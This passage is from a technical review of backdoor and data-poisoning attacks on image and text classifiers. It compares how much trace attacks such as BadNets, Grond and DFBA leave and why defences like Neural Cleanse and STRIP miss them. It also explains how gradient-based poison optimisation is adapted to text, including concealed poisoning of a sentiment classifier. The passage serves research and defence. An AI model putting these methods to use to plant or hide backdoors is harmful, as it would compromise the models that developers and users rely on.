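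One measure of the weights is an upper bound on how strongly any channel can amplify a change in its input. If the bound is 6, a change of size 0.1 can alter the channel's output by at most 0.6. When a backdoor relies on a few channels, they must react strongly to a small trigger, which can raise the bound. On CIFAR-10, the highest bound in the network was 6.1 for a clean model, 6.6 for BadNets and 17.8 for DFBA, which sends its signal through one channel per layer. It was 3.6 for Grond, which spreads the backdoor over many channels. Retraining the same attack with a different random start typically changed this measure by about 17%, so the small difference between BadNets and the clean model means little.

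This last measure needs only the weights. The others require the trigger or the poisoned images, which a defender usually does not have, so a defender may be unable to find even a large trace.

### No attack leaves small traces everywhere

Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks within each dataset on every measure and averaged the ranks. In the table, 0 is the smallest trace and 1 is the largest. Blend mixes a faint pattern into the image, and Adap-Blend is a version designed to make the features overlap.

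| Attack | Family | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed pattern | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Fixed pattern | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Invisible trigger | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Invisible trigger | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Adaptive | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Adaptive | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Clean-label | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
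| Grond | Clean-label | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Supply chain | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Supply chain | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest trace in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. No family has small traces in all three places. The two invisible-trigger attacks leave fairly large traces inside the model, while the adaptive attacks change the image more. Grond comes closest to hiding well in all three, but its change to the image is about average in size. Xu and Picek, two of the study's four authors, also helped design Grond.

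A rank correlation is +1 when two measures put the attacks in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues found an average correlation of +0.66 between two image measures, but −0.11 between an image measure and a feature measure and −0.24 between an image measure and a weight measure. Both negative figures are uncertain, because their 95% intervals included zero once the analysis accounted for dependence between results from the same attack. How little an attack changes the image is therefore a poor guide to the traces it leaves inside the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that fainter triggers cause larger internal traces, but the study by Tajalli and colleagues does not establish this.

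### Why a failed backdoor can look stealthy

Some of the small traces come from attacks that did not work. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. ViT-Small is a small vision transformer. The models in the first three columns were trained on data that was 5% poisoned.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | Imagenette, ResNet-18 | Imagenette, ResNet-18, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
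| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.7 |
| Blend | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 73.5 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 22.1 | 97.2 | 61.0 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 3.5 | 73.6 | 1.0 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 100 | 86.1 | 13.6 |
| Grond | 92.9 | 100 | 60.2 | 1.8 |

WaNet and BppAttack, the two attacks with invisible triggers, mostly fail on the transformer, but the other four succeed at least 99% of the time. Tajalli and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch, and its clean accuracy was only 80.6%, compared with 94.7% for ResNet-18. It may have learned too little to pick up a faint trigger, as Yang and colleagues suggested for their own transformers.

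If a network does not respond to a trigger, it produces nearly the same features with the trigger as without it. Measures of the trigger's internal effect are then very low, just as they would be for a well-hidden backdoor. One such measure is how much the trigger changes channel activations in the last convolutional layer. For BppAttack on Imagenette, it fell from 59 at the higher poisoning rate to 0.4 at the lower one, where the attack almost never worked.

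Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking without the 15 combinations whose success rate was below 60%. The same three attacks left the smallest traces. A stricter limit of 80% left only one combination each for Adap-Patch and Grond, so the researchers retrained both combinations 14 more times. In every run, Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score than any of 28 models with other backdoors, and Grond's bound on channel amplification was lower than any of theirs. But on two other measures, the two attacks' values overlapped with those of the other models.

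Among attacks that work, those that leave a small trace in the features or weights usually succeed less often. This trade-off does not apply to changes in the image, since BppAttack and DFBA change it very little and can still succeed almost every time.

### Defences that look for separate groups in the training data

A developer who holds the training data can try to find the poisoned images and retrain without them. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both do this by looking for a separate group within each class. Both rely on the network representing the poisoned images differently from clean images with the same label.

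Spectral signatures starts from a network trained on the suspect data. For each class, it computes the average feature vector μ and the direction v along which the features vary most. Each image with features f then receives the score

s = ((f − μ) · v)²

and the defence removes the images with the highest scores. Suppose a class has 900 clean images whose positions along v lie around 0, and 100 poisoned images around 5. The average is 0.5, so a typical clean image scores about 0.25 and a typical poisoned one about 20. The method works in this example because the gap between the groups accounts for most of the variation in the class. If the poisoned images lay around 1 instead, ordinary differences such as pose or background could determine v, and the ranking would say little about poisoning. This may be what happened when Saha and colleagues tested the defence on their hidden-trigger attack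 and it mostly removed clean images.

Activation clustering compresses the features of each class and divides the images into two groups. If one group is unusually small or clearly separate, the defence treats it as poisoned. But the clustering produces two groups even in a clean class, so the defence can remove many good images. This is probably one reason it lowered clean accuracy so much against Sleeper Agent.

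### Defences that reconstruct or reveal a trigger

Neural Cleanse needs only the finished model and some clean images. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

Σ L(f(T(x)), t) + λ · Σ |m|

Here T pastes the pattern using the BadNets formula. The first sum is low when the pattern makes the model classify all the clean images as class t, and the second keeps the patch small. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class, so the patch for that class should be much smaller than those for other classes.

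The defence flags a class if its patch is much smaller than the median patch size. It measures the difference in units of 1.48 times the median distance from that size, which makes each unit comparable to a standard deviation, and the usual limit is 2 units. If the median size is 60 and the median distance is 10, a patch of size 15 is (60 − 15) / 14.8, or about 3, units below the median, so the defence would flag that class. The method assumes that one small pattern works on every image, so it can miss the input-aware attack and triggers that cover the whole image.

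STRIP, which blends clean pictures into each input while the model is in use, relies on the model's uncertainty. An ordinary picture of a cat produces uncertain answers when the defence blends it with trucks and birds, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

STRIP blends each input with other images and rejects it if the model's class probabilities have unusually low entropy. With two classes, an even split gives an entropy of 1 bit, while 99% confidence in one class gives 0.08 bits. STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending and overrides the rest of the image. Sleeper Agent's trigger works on images of one source class, and blending weakens the features of that class as well as the trigger. This may be why STRIP stopped only a minority of Sleeper Agent's attacks.

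### Defences that repair the model

Pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on a few neurons or channels that contribute little to classifying ordinary images. One version removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Another, channel Lipschitz pruning, removes the channels with the highest bounds on amplification and needs no images. According to Tajalli and colleagues, many attacks that leave only small traces in the image or the features still fail against it. Grond was designed with this kind of defence in mind.

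Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean images, which is meant to make the backdoor fade. Clean images rarely contain the trigger, so this training doesn't directly penalise the model for responding to it. The response weakens only if the weights that carry it change for other reasons. Newer methods therefore do more to change those weights. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the suspect model to focus on the same parts of each image as a clean "teacher" model. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons in the ways that cause the most errors, because such disturbances tend to make backdoor neurons push images into the target class.

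Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and compared the results with the traces they had measured, after adjusting for the dataset and each attack's initial success rate. Results for defences that reconstruct a trigger were most closely related to the image measures, results for those that search for poisoned samples to the feature measures, and results for those that repair the model to the weight measures. No single measure predicted the outcome of every defence, so an attack that passes one test may still have left a trace that the test does not detect.

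### Attacks designed against the separation assumption

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which Qi and colleagues published in 2023, are attacks that target the assumption behind spectral signatures and activation clustering, that triggered and clean images have separable features. They weaken the link the network learns between the trigger and the target class, so the features of triggered images overlap more with those of clean ones. They also use a fainter trigger in training than at test time.

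A weaker link can also make the backdoor less reliable. The table shows the success rates in per cent that Tajalli and colleagues measured on ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Adap-Patch, 5% poisoned | Adap-Patch, 0.3% | Adap-Blend, 5% | Adap-Blend, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.1 | 92.2 | 53.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7 | 3.0 | 90.6 | 82.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.6 | 0.3 | 96.4 | 81.6 |
| Imagenette | 20.2 | 0.6 | 94.9 | 54.4 |

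Adap-Blend's success rate exceeded 80% in six of the eight cases, but Adap-Patch's did so in only one. On CIFAR-10, both attacks worked better with fewer poisoned images, the opposite of the usual pattern. Adap-Patch's one good result was repeatable. In 15 runs with three different target classes, its success rate was always at least 71.5%, and it reached 80% in 13 of them.

These results show that a backdoor can work without its poisoned images forming a clearly separate group in the features. But an attacker could not count on Adap-Patch working on a new dataset, and often has no chance to check. Adap-Blend is more dependable, though its change to the image is among the larger ones in the study.

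### What happens when defences are tested again

Most defences look effective in the papers that introduce them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the testing in 183 defence papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10 (the review is inconsistent about whether they also used other datasets), and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. Only 58% considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, and the newest of the top five dated from around 2020.

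Many papers also left out information users need. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, without which a defence that ruins the model can look successful. About 5% gave the running time, and only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

The same team then tested 16 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four kinds of network. None of the five was a hidden-trigger attack. The next table shows some of the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and networks. PDB plants a second backdoor during training to suppress the attacker's. I-BAU searches for patterns that mislead the model and trains it to ignore them. Metasift tries to pick out clean training images.

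| Defence | Attack success rate, 5% poisoned (%) | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned (%) | Clean accuracy, no poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 69.1 |
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| PDB | 22.0 | 62.2 | 71.6 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 12.6 |

NAD and PDB gave the best balance. The last column matters because most models that a cautious developer checks will have no backdoor, and some defences damage those models too. The averages also hide large differences between attacks. NAD and PDB reduced the success rate to 1% or less for some simple triggers, but Narcissus was much harder to remove without losing a lot of accuracy.

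The defences ranked very differently on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which had ruined the CIFAR-100 models, both reduced attack success to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. NAD and I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy, and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Metasift probably needs different settings for each dataset. Abad and colleagues used the default settings throughout and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A user who doesn't know whether a model has been attacked would also struggle to choose settings, because they couldn't measure the attack's success rate.

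The team also tested three methods for detecting whether a model has a backdoor, including Neural Cleanse and BAN. These methods found working BadNets backdoors in several kinds of network but missed those planted by Narcissus. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied considerably for more than half of the defences, so a single run is weak evidence that a defence works.

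The review recommends testing defences against attacks that are stealthy in different ways, and it lists Grond as stealthy in the image, the features and the weights. Later measurements by Tajalli, who also worked on the review, support that description of Grond for the weights but much less for the image.

### Other triggers that activate the same backdoor

All of these tests count a backdoor as removed when the attacker's original trigger stops working, but a different trigger may still work. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) looked for other triggers using only the poisoned model and some test images, without the original trigger or the training data.

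One study first made the classifier less sensitive to small changes by adding random noise to many copies of an image, cleaning each copy with a denoising network and taking the classifier's most common answer. An adversarial example needs large changes to fool this smoothed classifier, and such changes tend to look meaningful to people. On poisoned classifiers, the changes often contained dense spots of colour, usually in colours from the trigger. A person then picked a spot and turned it into a patch by cropping it or by filling a square with its main colour.

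The patches worked on new images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on classifiers for two or five ImageNet classes. Sun and colleagues had poisoned some of these classifiers with Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack. The clean-label attack is by Turner and colleagues.

| Attack | Original trigger, two classes | Substitute, two classes | Original trigger, five classes | Substitute, five classes |
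|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.6 | 98.8 | 72.6 | 89.2 |
| Hidden trigger | 94.0 | 99.8 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Clean-label | 90.0 | 93.8 | 59.0 | 67.9 |

The substitute patches outperformed the original trigger on all six classifiers. The comparison somewhat favours them, because at least the 89.2% figure is for the best of several patches. The two-class tests also used only 50 images. The patches were not just ordinary adversarial examples, since the same procedure did not break clean classifiers. In a user study, people with no experience of backdoors made patches that succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones.

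A defender who has the model can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, even if the trigger was kept out of the training data. In Sun and colleagues' user study, the five people who used the researchers' method correctly identified 89% of the models as clean or poisoned, compared with 52% for five people who used maps of the pixels that mattered most to the classifier. However, someone other than the original attacker could also find and exploit the backdoor, and blocking one known patch is not enough. The study covered only patch triggers, so the method may not work for warps or blended patterns.

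### Searching for new triggers after a repair

A more recent study by Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tests whether new triggers still work after a defence has repaired the model. It estimates a backdoor direction d by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger, and scaling the result to length 1. It then uses projected gradient descent to find a small change to an image that maximises

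J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β · (φ(x) · d)

CE is the cross-entropy loss for the target class t, and φ(x) is the image's position in feature space. The first term favours changes that make the model output the target class. The second, with weight β, favours changes that move the features in the same direction as the original trigger did.

The team repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with BAN or NAD and then ran the search on the repaired models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, where guessing would give about 10%.

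| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | New triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences disable the original trigger but leave the backdoor in place. They state in the introduction that the new triggers have a success rate above 90%, but none of these results is that high.

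The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The search changes each image separately and has full access to the model, just like an ordinary adversarial attack. Before any repair, an ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction reached the target class at least 97% of the time for BadNets, WaNet and Blend, with a perturbation budget of 8. The search might also succeed on a model that never had a backdoor, but the paper reports no such test, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor.

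Another experiment is ambiguous in the same way. The team trained the BadNets model to classify images with the new triggers correctly, but the same triggers still succeeded 97.7% of the time. This could mean that the backdoor is very persistent, or that a few rounds of extra training are not enough to make any network resist adversarial examples, with or without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they tested clean classifiers and reused the same patch on many images, but they did not repair the models first.

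### Removing a direction from a vision transformer

If a backdoor depends on a single direction inside the model, a defender who knew that direction could remove it from the weights. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested this on pretrained transformers with backdoors from several attacks, including BadNets, WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack. They took the average difference between the model's activations for images with and without the trigger, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction r. They then changed the weight matrices W that write to the model's internal representation:

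W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The new weights can no longer write along r. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have written (2, 1). The part along r has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). This vector is at right angles to r, and what the layer wrote in other directions is unchanged.

The table shows averages for the 33 models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. The last column gives accuracy after the edit on images with the trigger.

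| Dataset | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Accuracy with trigger after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All models | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

The success rate fell below 5% for every attack except the blended pattern on CIFAR-100. Accuracy stayed lower on triggered images than on clean ones, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least partly to the trigger distorting the picture. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class, so the direction can itself activate the backdoor.

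The set includes models that learned WaNet well, but WaNet mostly failed on the ViT-Small that Tajalli and colleagues trained from scratch. Pretraining may therefore help a transformer learn a faint trigger, though the two studies' networks also differed in size.

Karayalçin and colleagues do not offer the edit as a defence, because calculating the direction requires the trigger. A defender would first have to reconstruct a trigger, and existing reconstruction methods often fail on invisible and image-dependent triggers, where such a repair would be most useful. Karayalçin and colleagues also measured the edit's effect only on the original trigger, so a substitute trigger of the kind Sun and colleagues found might still work.

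## Why optimising images does not carry over to text

Feature matching and gradient matching have different objectives, but both update the pixels by projected gradient descent. Each update moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective and keeps it within the perturbation budget. Saha and colleagues ran 5,000 of these updates to make their hidden-trigger poisons, and Geiping and colleagues made the steps smaller as the search went on.

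An attacker might want to do the same to a text classifier, for example by making a film's title the trigger without putting it in any training example. Text models also have features and gradients, so both objectives still make sense, but the update step is difficult to carry out on text.

### The pixel update applied to a sentence

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model then looks up each number's embedding, a vector learned in training. All later calculations use these vectors.

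Suppose the attacker wants to alter the word "dull" in the training sentence "The film was dull", and "dull" is token number 8,120. The method used to update pixels would need to know how fast the objective changes as this number rises slightly. But the number only marks the word's place in a list, so there is no token 8,120.3, and token 8,121 might be an unrelated word such as "harbour".

The objective does have a slope with respect to the embedding of "dull". *PerturbScore* (2023) writes a one-step attack on text as

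δ = α · sign(∇_X f(X, y))

Here X contains the sentence's embeddings, y is its label, f is the model and α is the step size. This is the one-step method for images, with embeddings in place of pixels, so the attacker can compute the gradient and take the step.

The updated vector normally belongs to no token, and an attacker who only supplies training data cannot deliver the vector itself, because the victim's model looks up its own embeddings from the text. The attacker therefore has to convert the vector back into a token, and the obvious choice is the nearest one.

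### Pixels are whole numbers too

Image files store only whole-number pixel values, so images are discrete too, although the difficulty is often explained by saying that images are continuous and text is discrete. A gradient step rarely lands exactly on a whole number, so the result has to be rounded, and a value of 131.4 is stored as 131. Rounding moves a value by at most 0.5, and by about 0.25 on average, while the budget allows changes of up to 16. Some values go up and others go down, so over thousands of values the effects on the objective largely cancel.

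Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ignored the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers while searching for adversarial examples, then rounded the result. They report that rounding made the attack slightly weaker. Where necessary, they restored its strength by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed.

Rounding can do more harm than this suggests. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 published programs and found that 14 became less successful after rounding. The one-step attack's success rate barely fell, from 98.61% to 98.58%, and the rate for a many-step version that changes pixels by whole numbers did not fall at all. But DeepFool's success rate fell from 100% to 23%, and the rate for one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks fell from 100% to 10%. Both attacks search for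 a very small change that causes a mistake, so the altered image probably lies just across the decision boundary, where a rounding error can push it back. Bu and colleagues used each program's default settings, which may not have included the repair step.

A poisoned image is less fragile because it only has to match certain features or a certain gradient closely, rather than stay on one side of a boundary. A small rounding error should make the match only slightly worse. Rounding becomes a serious problem when the whole change is about as small as the rounding error, as with LIRA's faintest triggers.

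Rounding can also work for problems that have nothing to do with images. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who deletes or duplicates records in a dataset to change a statistical estimate. Each record has a whole-number weight, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if it stays and 2 if there are two copies. The attacker first lets the weights take any value, lowers the objective by gradient descent, and then rounds. In a simulated dataset of 200 records, this moved an estimate from about 2 to almost exactly 0 with a budget of 100 changes. Naveiro and colleagues also give a limit on how much rounding can worsen the objective F:

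F(ŵ) − F(w) ≤ ∇F(w) · (ŵ − w) + (ξ/2) · ‖ŵ − w‖²

Here, w is the unrounded weights, ŵ is the rounded weights, and ξ limits how fast the slope of F can change. Both terms on the right become small when ŵ is close to w. So a discrete problem can be easy to solve with gradients as long as a valid point is always nearby, which is true for pixels but may not be for tokens.

### A vocabulary of three words

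Suppose a model knows only three words, and each has an embedding with two values, u and v. The attacker wants to replace "dull" in "The film was dull" so as to lower the objective

J(u, v) = 0.1u² + 0.7v² − 0.6u − 0.8v

At "dull", J is 0 and falls fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the three words and two points that the attacker can reach by stepping in this direction.

| Point | Position (u, v) | J | Is there a word here? |
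|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | (0, 0) | 0 | Yes |
| After a step of length 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.52 | No |
| After a step of length 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | −0.06 | No |
| "Tuesday" | (1, 2) | 0.70 | Yes |
| "slow" | (3, 0) | −0.90 | Yes |

A step of length 1 lowers J to −0.52, but the nearest word to the new position is still "dull". Going back to the nearest word undoes the step, and the next attempt repeats this. After a step of length 2, the nearest word is "Tuesday", which makes J worse than at the start and turns the sentence into nonsense. Another step of length 2 from "Tuesday" ends closest to "dull", so the search alternates between these two words forever. It never reaches "slow", the only word that would help, because no step of any length from "dull" in the direction of steepest descent ends closer to "slow" than to "Tuesday".

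The attacker could instead let the vector move freely and choose the nearest word only at the end. The lowest point of J is at (3, 0.57), and this would work here only because the word "slow" happens to be close to it. A real vocabulary may have no word near the lowest point, and in a longer passage the best choice for one position depends on the tokens in the others.

The example also shows why the slope is a less reliable guide for tokens than for pixels. If the slope at "dull" stayed the same everywhere, moving to "Tuesday" would change J by −2.2 and moving to "slow" by −1.8. The actual changes are +0.70 and −0.90, so ranking the words by slope would put the harmful one above the useful one. If there were a valid point 0.1 away in the direction of steepest fall, the predicted change would be −0.100 and the actual change −0.095. Pixels allow such short moves, so the attacker can recompute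 the slope after each one, but text has no small step that both stays valid and changes the objective predictably.

Naveiro and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. One of their attacks ranked all the records by slope once, then changed as many as the budget allowed. It stalled at larger budgets because the first changes made the ranking outdated. Recomputing the slopes along the way fixed this.

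### The number of candidates

There are even more possible images than possible texts, so the number of possible texts does not explain the difficulty. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapts gradient matching from images to text, using poisoned passages of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136. The number of possible passages has about 1,200 digits. In a CIFAR-10 image, changing each of the 3,072 colour values by at most 16 allows up to 33 levels per value, so the number of permitted versions has about 4,700 digits. For the ImageNet pictures that Saha and colleagues used, it has about 229,000 digits.

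A single gradient calculation gives image attackers a useful direction for every pixel at once, so they never have to try these versions one by one. A few hundred or a few thousand steps are enough. For text, trying every replacement of just one token in a 256-token passage would take about 12.6 million trials. The number of candidates matters for text mainly because the attacker has no reliable way to skip most of them.

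Bouaziz and colleagues write that choosing the tokens amounts to solving a high-dimensional non-linear integer program, "which is intractable". An integer program is a problem whose solution must consist of whole numbers, so the search for a poisoned image is one too. Finding the best solution may be infeasible in both cases, but an attacker only needs one that works. For images, ordinary gradient descent followed by rounding usually finds one.

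### Text has no invisible change

An image attacker can change thousands of pixel values within a small perturbation budget without anyone noticing. No similar limit works for text. The natural choice is to limit the number of tokens changed, but a single change can be obvious or alter the meaning completely. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives the example of inserting "not", which changes one token and can reverse a sentence. In a clean-label attack, this could ruin the poison, because "The film was not good" no longer fits the label "positive". *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023), which adapts an image-poisoning method to text, gives the example of a replacement that turns "I love you" into "I the you".

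Limiting how far each embedding may move does not solve the problem either. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that replacing every word in a sentence with a close neighbour in embedding space would often make the sentence ungrammatical, and readers would notice.

Attackers therefore use indirect measures of how natural a text looks. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) penalises a poisoned text if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, exceeds a threshold taken from clean training data. This discourages strings of unrelated words, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning for its label.

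Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, describe a related trade-off for ordinary text backdoors, which do put the trigger in the training data. Inserting a rare string such as "qb" works well but looks wrong, while rewriting the sentence in a particular style or grammatical form looks more natural but is less effective. They attribute this to the high information content of text. Most pixels in a photograph resemble their neighbours, so people barely notice small changes to them, whereas most words in a sentence matter to its meaning.

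The lack of an invisible change to text hinders an attacker more when people will read the training data closely. *Winter Soldier* uses a matching objective with no term for fluency. Its poisons make up less than 0.005% of the tokens in a training set of billions, so a person is unlikely to come across them, although an automatic filter might remove strange passages. Odd wording would be much riskier in a small set of labelled reviews that someone checks by hand. The lack of a small valid step makes the search for poisons harder even if nobody reads the result.

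### Text that comes back as different tokens

Even a good sequence of tokens may change before it reaches the model, because the attacker publishes text and the victim's tokeniser splits it again. Suppose the vocabulary contains "note", "book" and "notebook", and the search chooses "note" followed directly by "book". The published text is "notebook", which the tokeniser may encode as a single token. The model then receives one embedding instead of the two the attacker planned for, and the gradient the attacker calculated no longer applies.

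Bouaziz and colleagues report that this happens "quite often" with the random token sequences they use as secret prompts, the inputs that should activate the hidden behaviour. They solve it by turning each sequence into text, splitting the text into tokens again and using the new tokens as the prompt. This is easy for a random prompt, because any random sequence will do, but harder for a poisoned passage, whose exact tokens the attacker chose for their combined effect on the gradient. The attacker would have to check how well the passage still works after the tokeniser splits it again.

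Images saved in a lossless format do not have this problem. An image classifier usually rescales the stored whole-number pixel values, for instance to between 0 and 1, and reversing the calculation recovers them exactly. Lossy compression or resizing can change the pixel values, but usually only slightly, whereas splitting text differently gives the model different tokens.

The attacker also needs to know which tokeniser the victim uses, because a different one may not split a passage as planned. Bouaziz and colleagues assume the attacker knows this, as do Xue and colleagues, who suggest that an attacker could find it in a model's public documentation.

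### How papers describe the difficulty

A text model has gradients with respect to its embeddings but not with respect to the choice of token, so gradient descent can't adjust a token in small steps as it does a pixel. Researchers can still optimise text, but they need an extra step to turn gradients into valid tokens. Papers often describe the lack of pixel-style updates in words that seem to rule out gradients, or even optimisation, altogether.

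Gradients can be used to attack text models, but not by optimising the tokens directly. Alzantot and colleagues write that the gradient of the loss cannot be computed with respect to the input words, which is correct for words as entries in a list. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* goes further and describes the data space as discrete, "hence not permitting gradient-based optimization", but the same paper presents a gradient-based attack that reduced one model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%.

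In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) write that they could take a gradient step on a poisoned example if the input were continuous, "as in images". They are right that text does not allow this step. Stored images are not continuous either, but their valid values lie close together and in order, which is all an image attacker needs.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) explains that image methods do not apply directly to text because an altered embedding does not necessarily correspond to a valid word. The attacker can compute the gradient and use it to alter the embedding, but may be unable to turn the result back into text. *SemAttack* (2022) describes using the gradient directly to choose replacement tokens as difficult. Its attack optimises a change to the embeddings, maps the result back to tokens and repeats the process.

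Other methods that move between embeddings and tokens guard against the failures in the three-word example. The attack in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) moves an embedding in a promising direction and switches to the nearest token, but rejects the switch if it makes the result worse, which would have ruled out "Tuesday". *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) searches for a single word that makes a translation system ignore a sentence. It tries several nearby tokens instead of only the nearest, to find one that reads naturally.

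*LAMP* (2022) tackles a problem close to gradient matching, but to recover private text rather than to poison a model. It tries to reconstruct a piece of text from the gradient that the text produced in training. It alternates between gradient descent on the embeddings and a search over actual tokens that uses a language model to favour natural wording.

Xue and colleagues state that direct gradient-based optimisation over token choices "is not possible". The claim is accurate only because it is limited to direct optimisation over tokens, since their own attack uses gradients with respect to the embeddings to pick out promising replacements. The attack then calculates the true objective for each candidate and makes a replacement only if the objective improves.

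## How hidden triggers have been built for text instead

An attacker cannot change a token gradually but can use a gradient to choose which replacements to try. Alternatively, the attacker can assign probabilities to the possible tokens, adjust those probabilities gradually, and sample a text from them at the end. Both methods come from research on adversarial examples and have since been used to make poisoned texts that do not contain the trigger.

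### Choosing replacements with a gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, made a news classifier mislabel articles by changing a few characters. They represent each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the character's own entry is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 to a different entry, so the estimated change in the loss J is

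ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

If the slope is 0.2 for the current character and 1.5 for a candidate, replacing the first with the second should raise the loss by about 1.3. One gradient calculation gives the slopes for every character at every position, so the program can rank all possible replacements without running the classifier on each. It then makes a replacement and calculates a new gradient for the altered text.

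Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one world news article made the classifier label it as science and technology. By changing up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

Replacing whole words was much harder, because the sentence had to keep its meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could make a film-review classifier mislabel only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

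The method's error comes from treating the slope as constant over the whole jump from one token to another. Wallace and colleagues reduce this error by checking the most promising candidates. Because their attack makes poisons, they calculate the adversarial loss after one simulated training step, where MetaPoison simulates two, and give each candidate token v the score

score(v) = e_v · g

Here e_v is the candidate's embedding, and g is the gradient of the adversarial loss after that step with respect to the embedding being replaced. The attack tries each of the 50 lowest-scoring tokens in the poison, recalculates the adversarial loss each time, and keeps the token that gives the lowest loss. In the earlier three-word example, this check would have chosen "slow" over "Tuesday". The attack can still miss a good token outside those 50, or a pair of tokens that help only when changed together.

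Like MetaPoison, the attack also averages the gradient over several surrogate models at different stages of training.

### Hiding a film title from a sentiment classifier

The attack Wallace and colleagues published in 2020 is the closest early counterpart to hidden triggers for images. Its trigger is an ordinary phrase, such as the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die", which is meant to make a sentiment classifier label negative reviews that contain it as positive. Reviewers will write the title themselves, so the attacker does not have to alter any test input.

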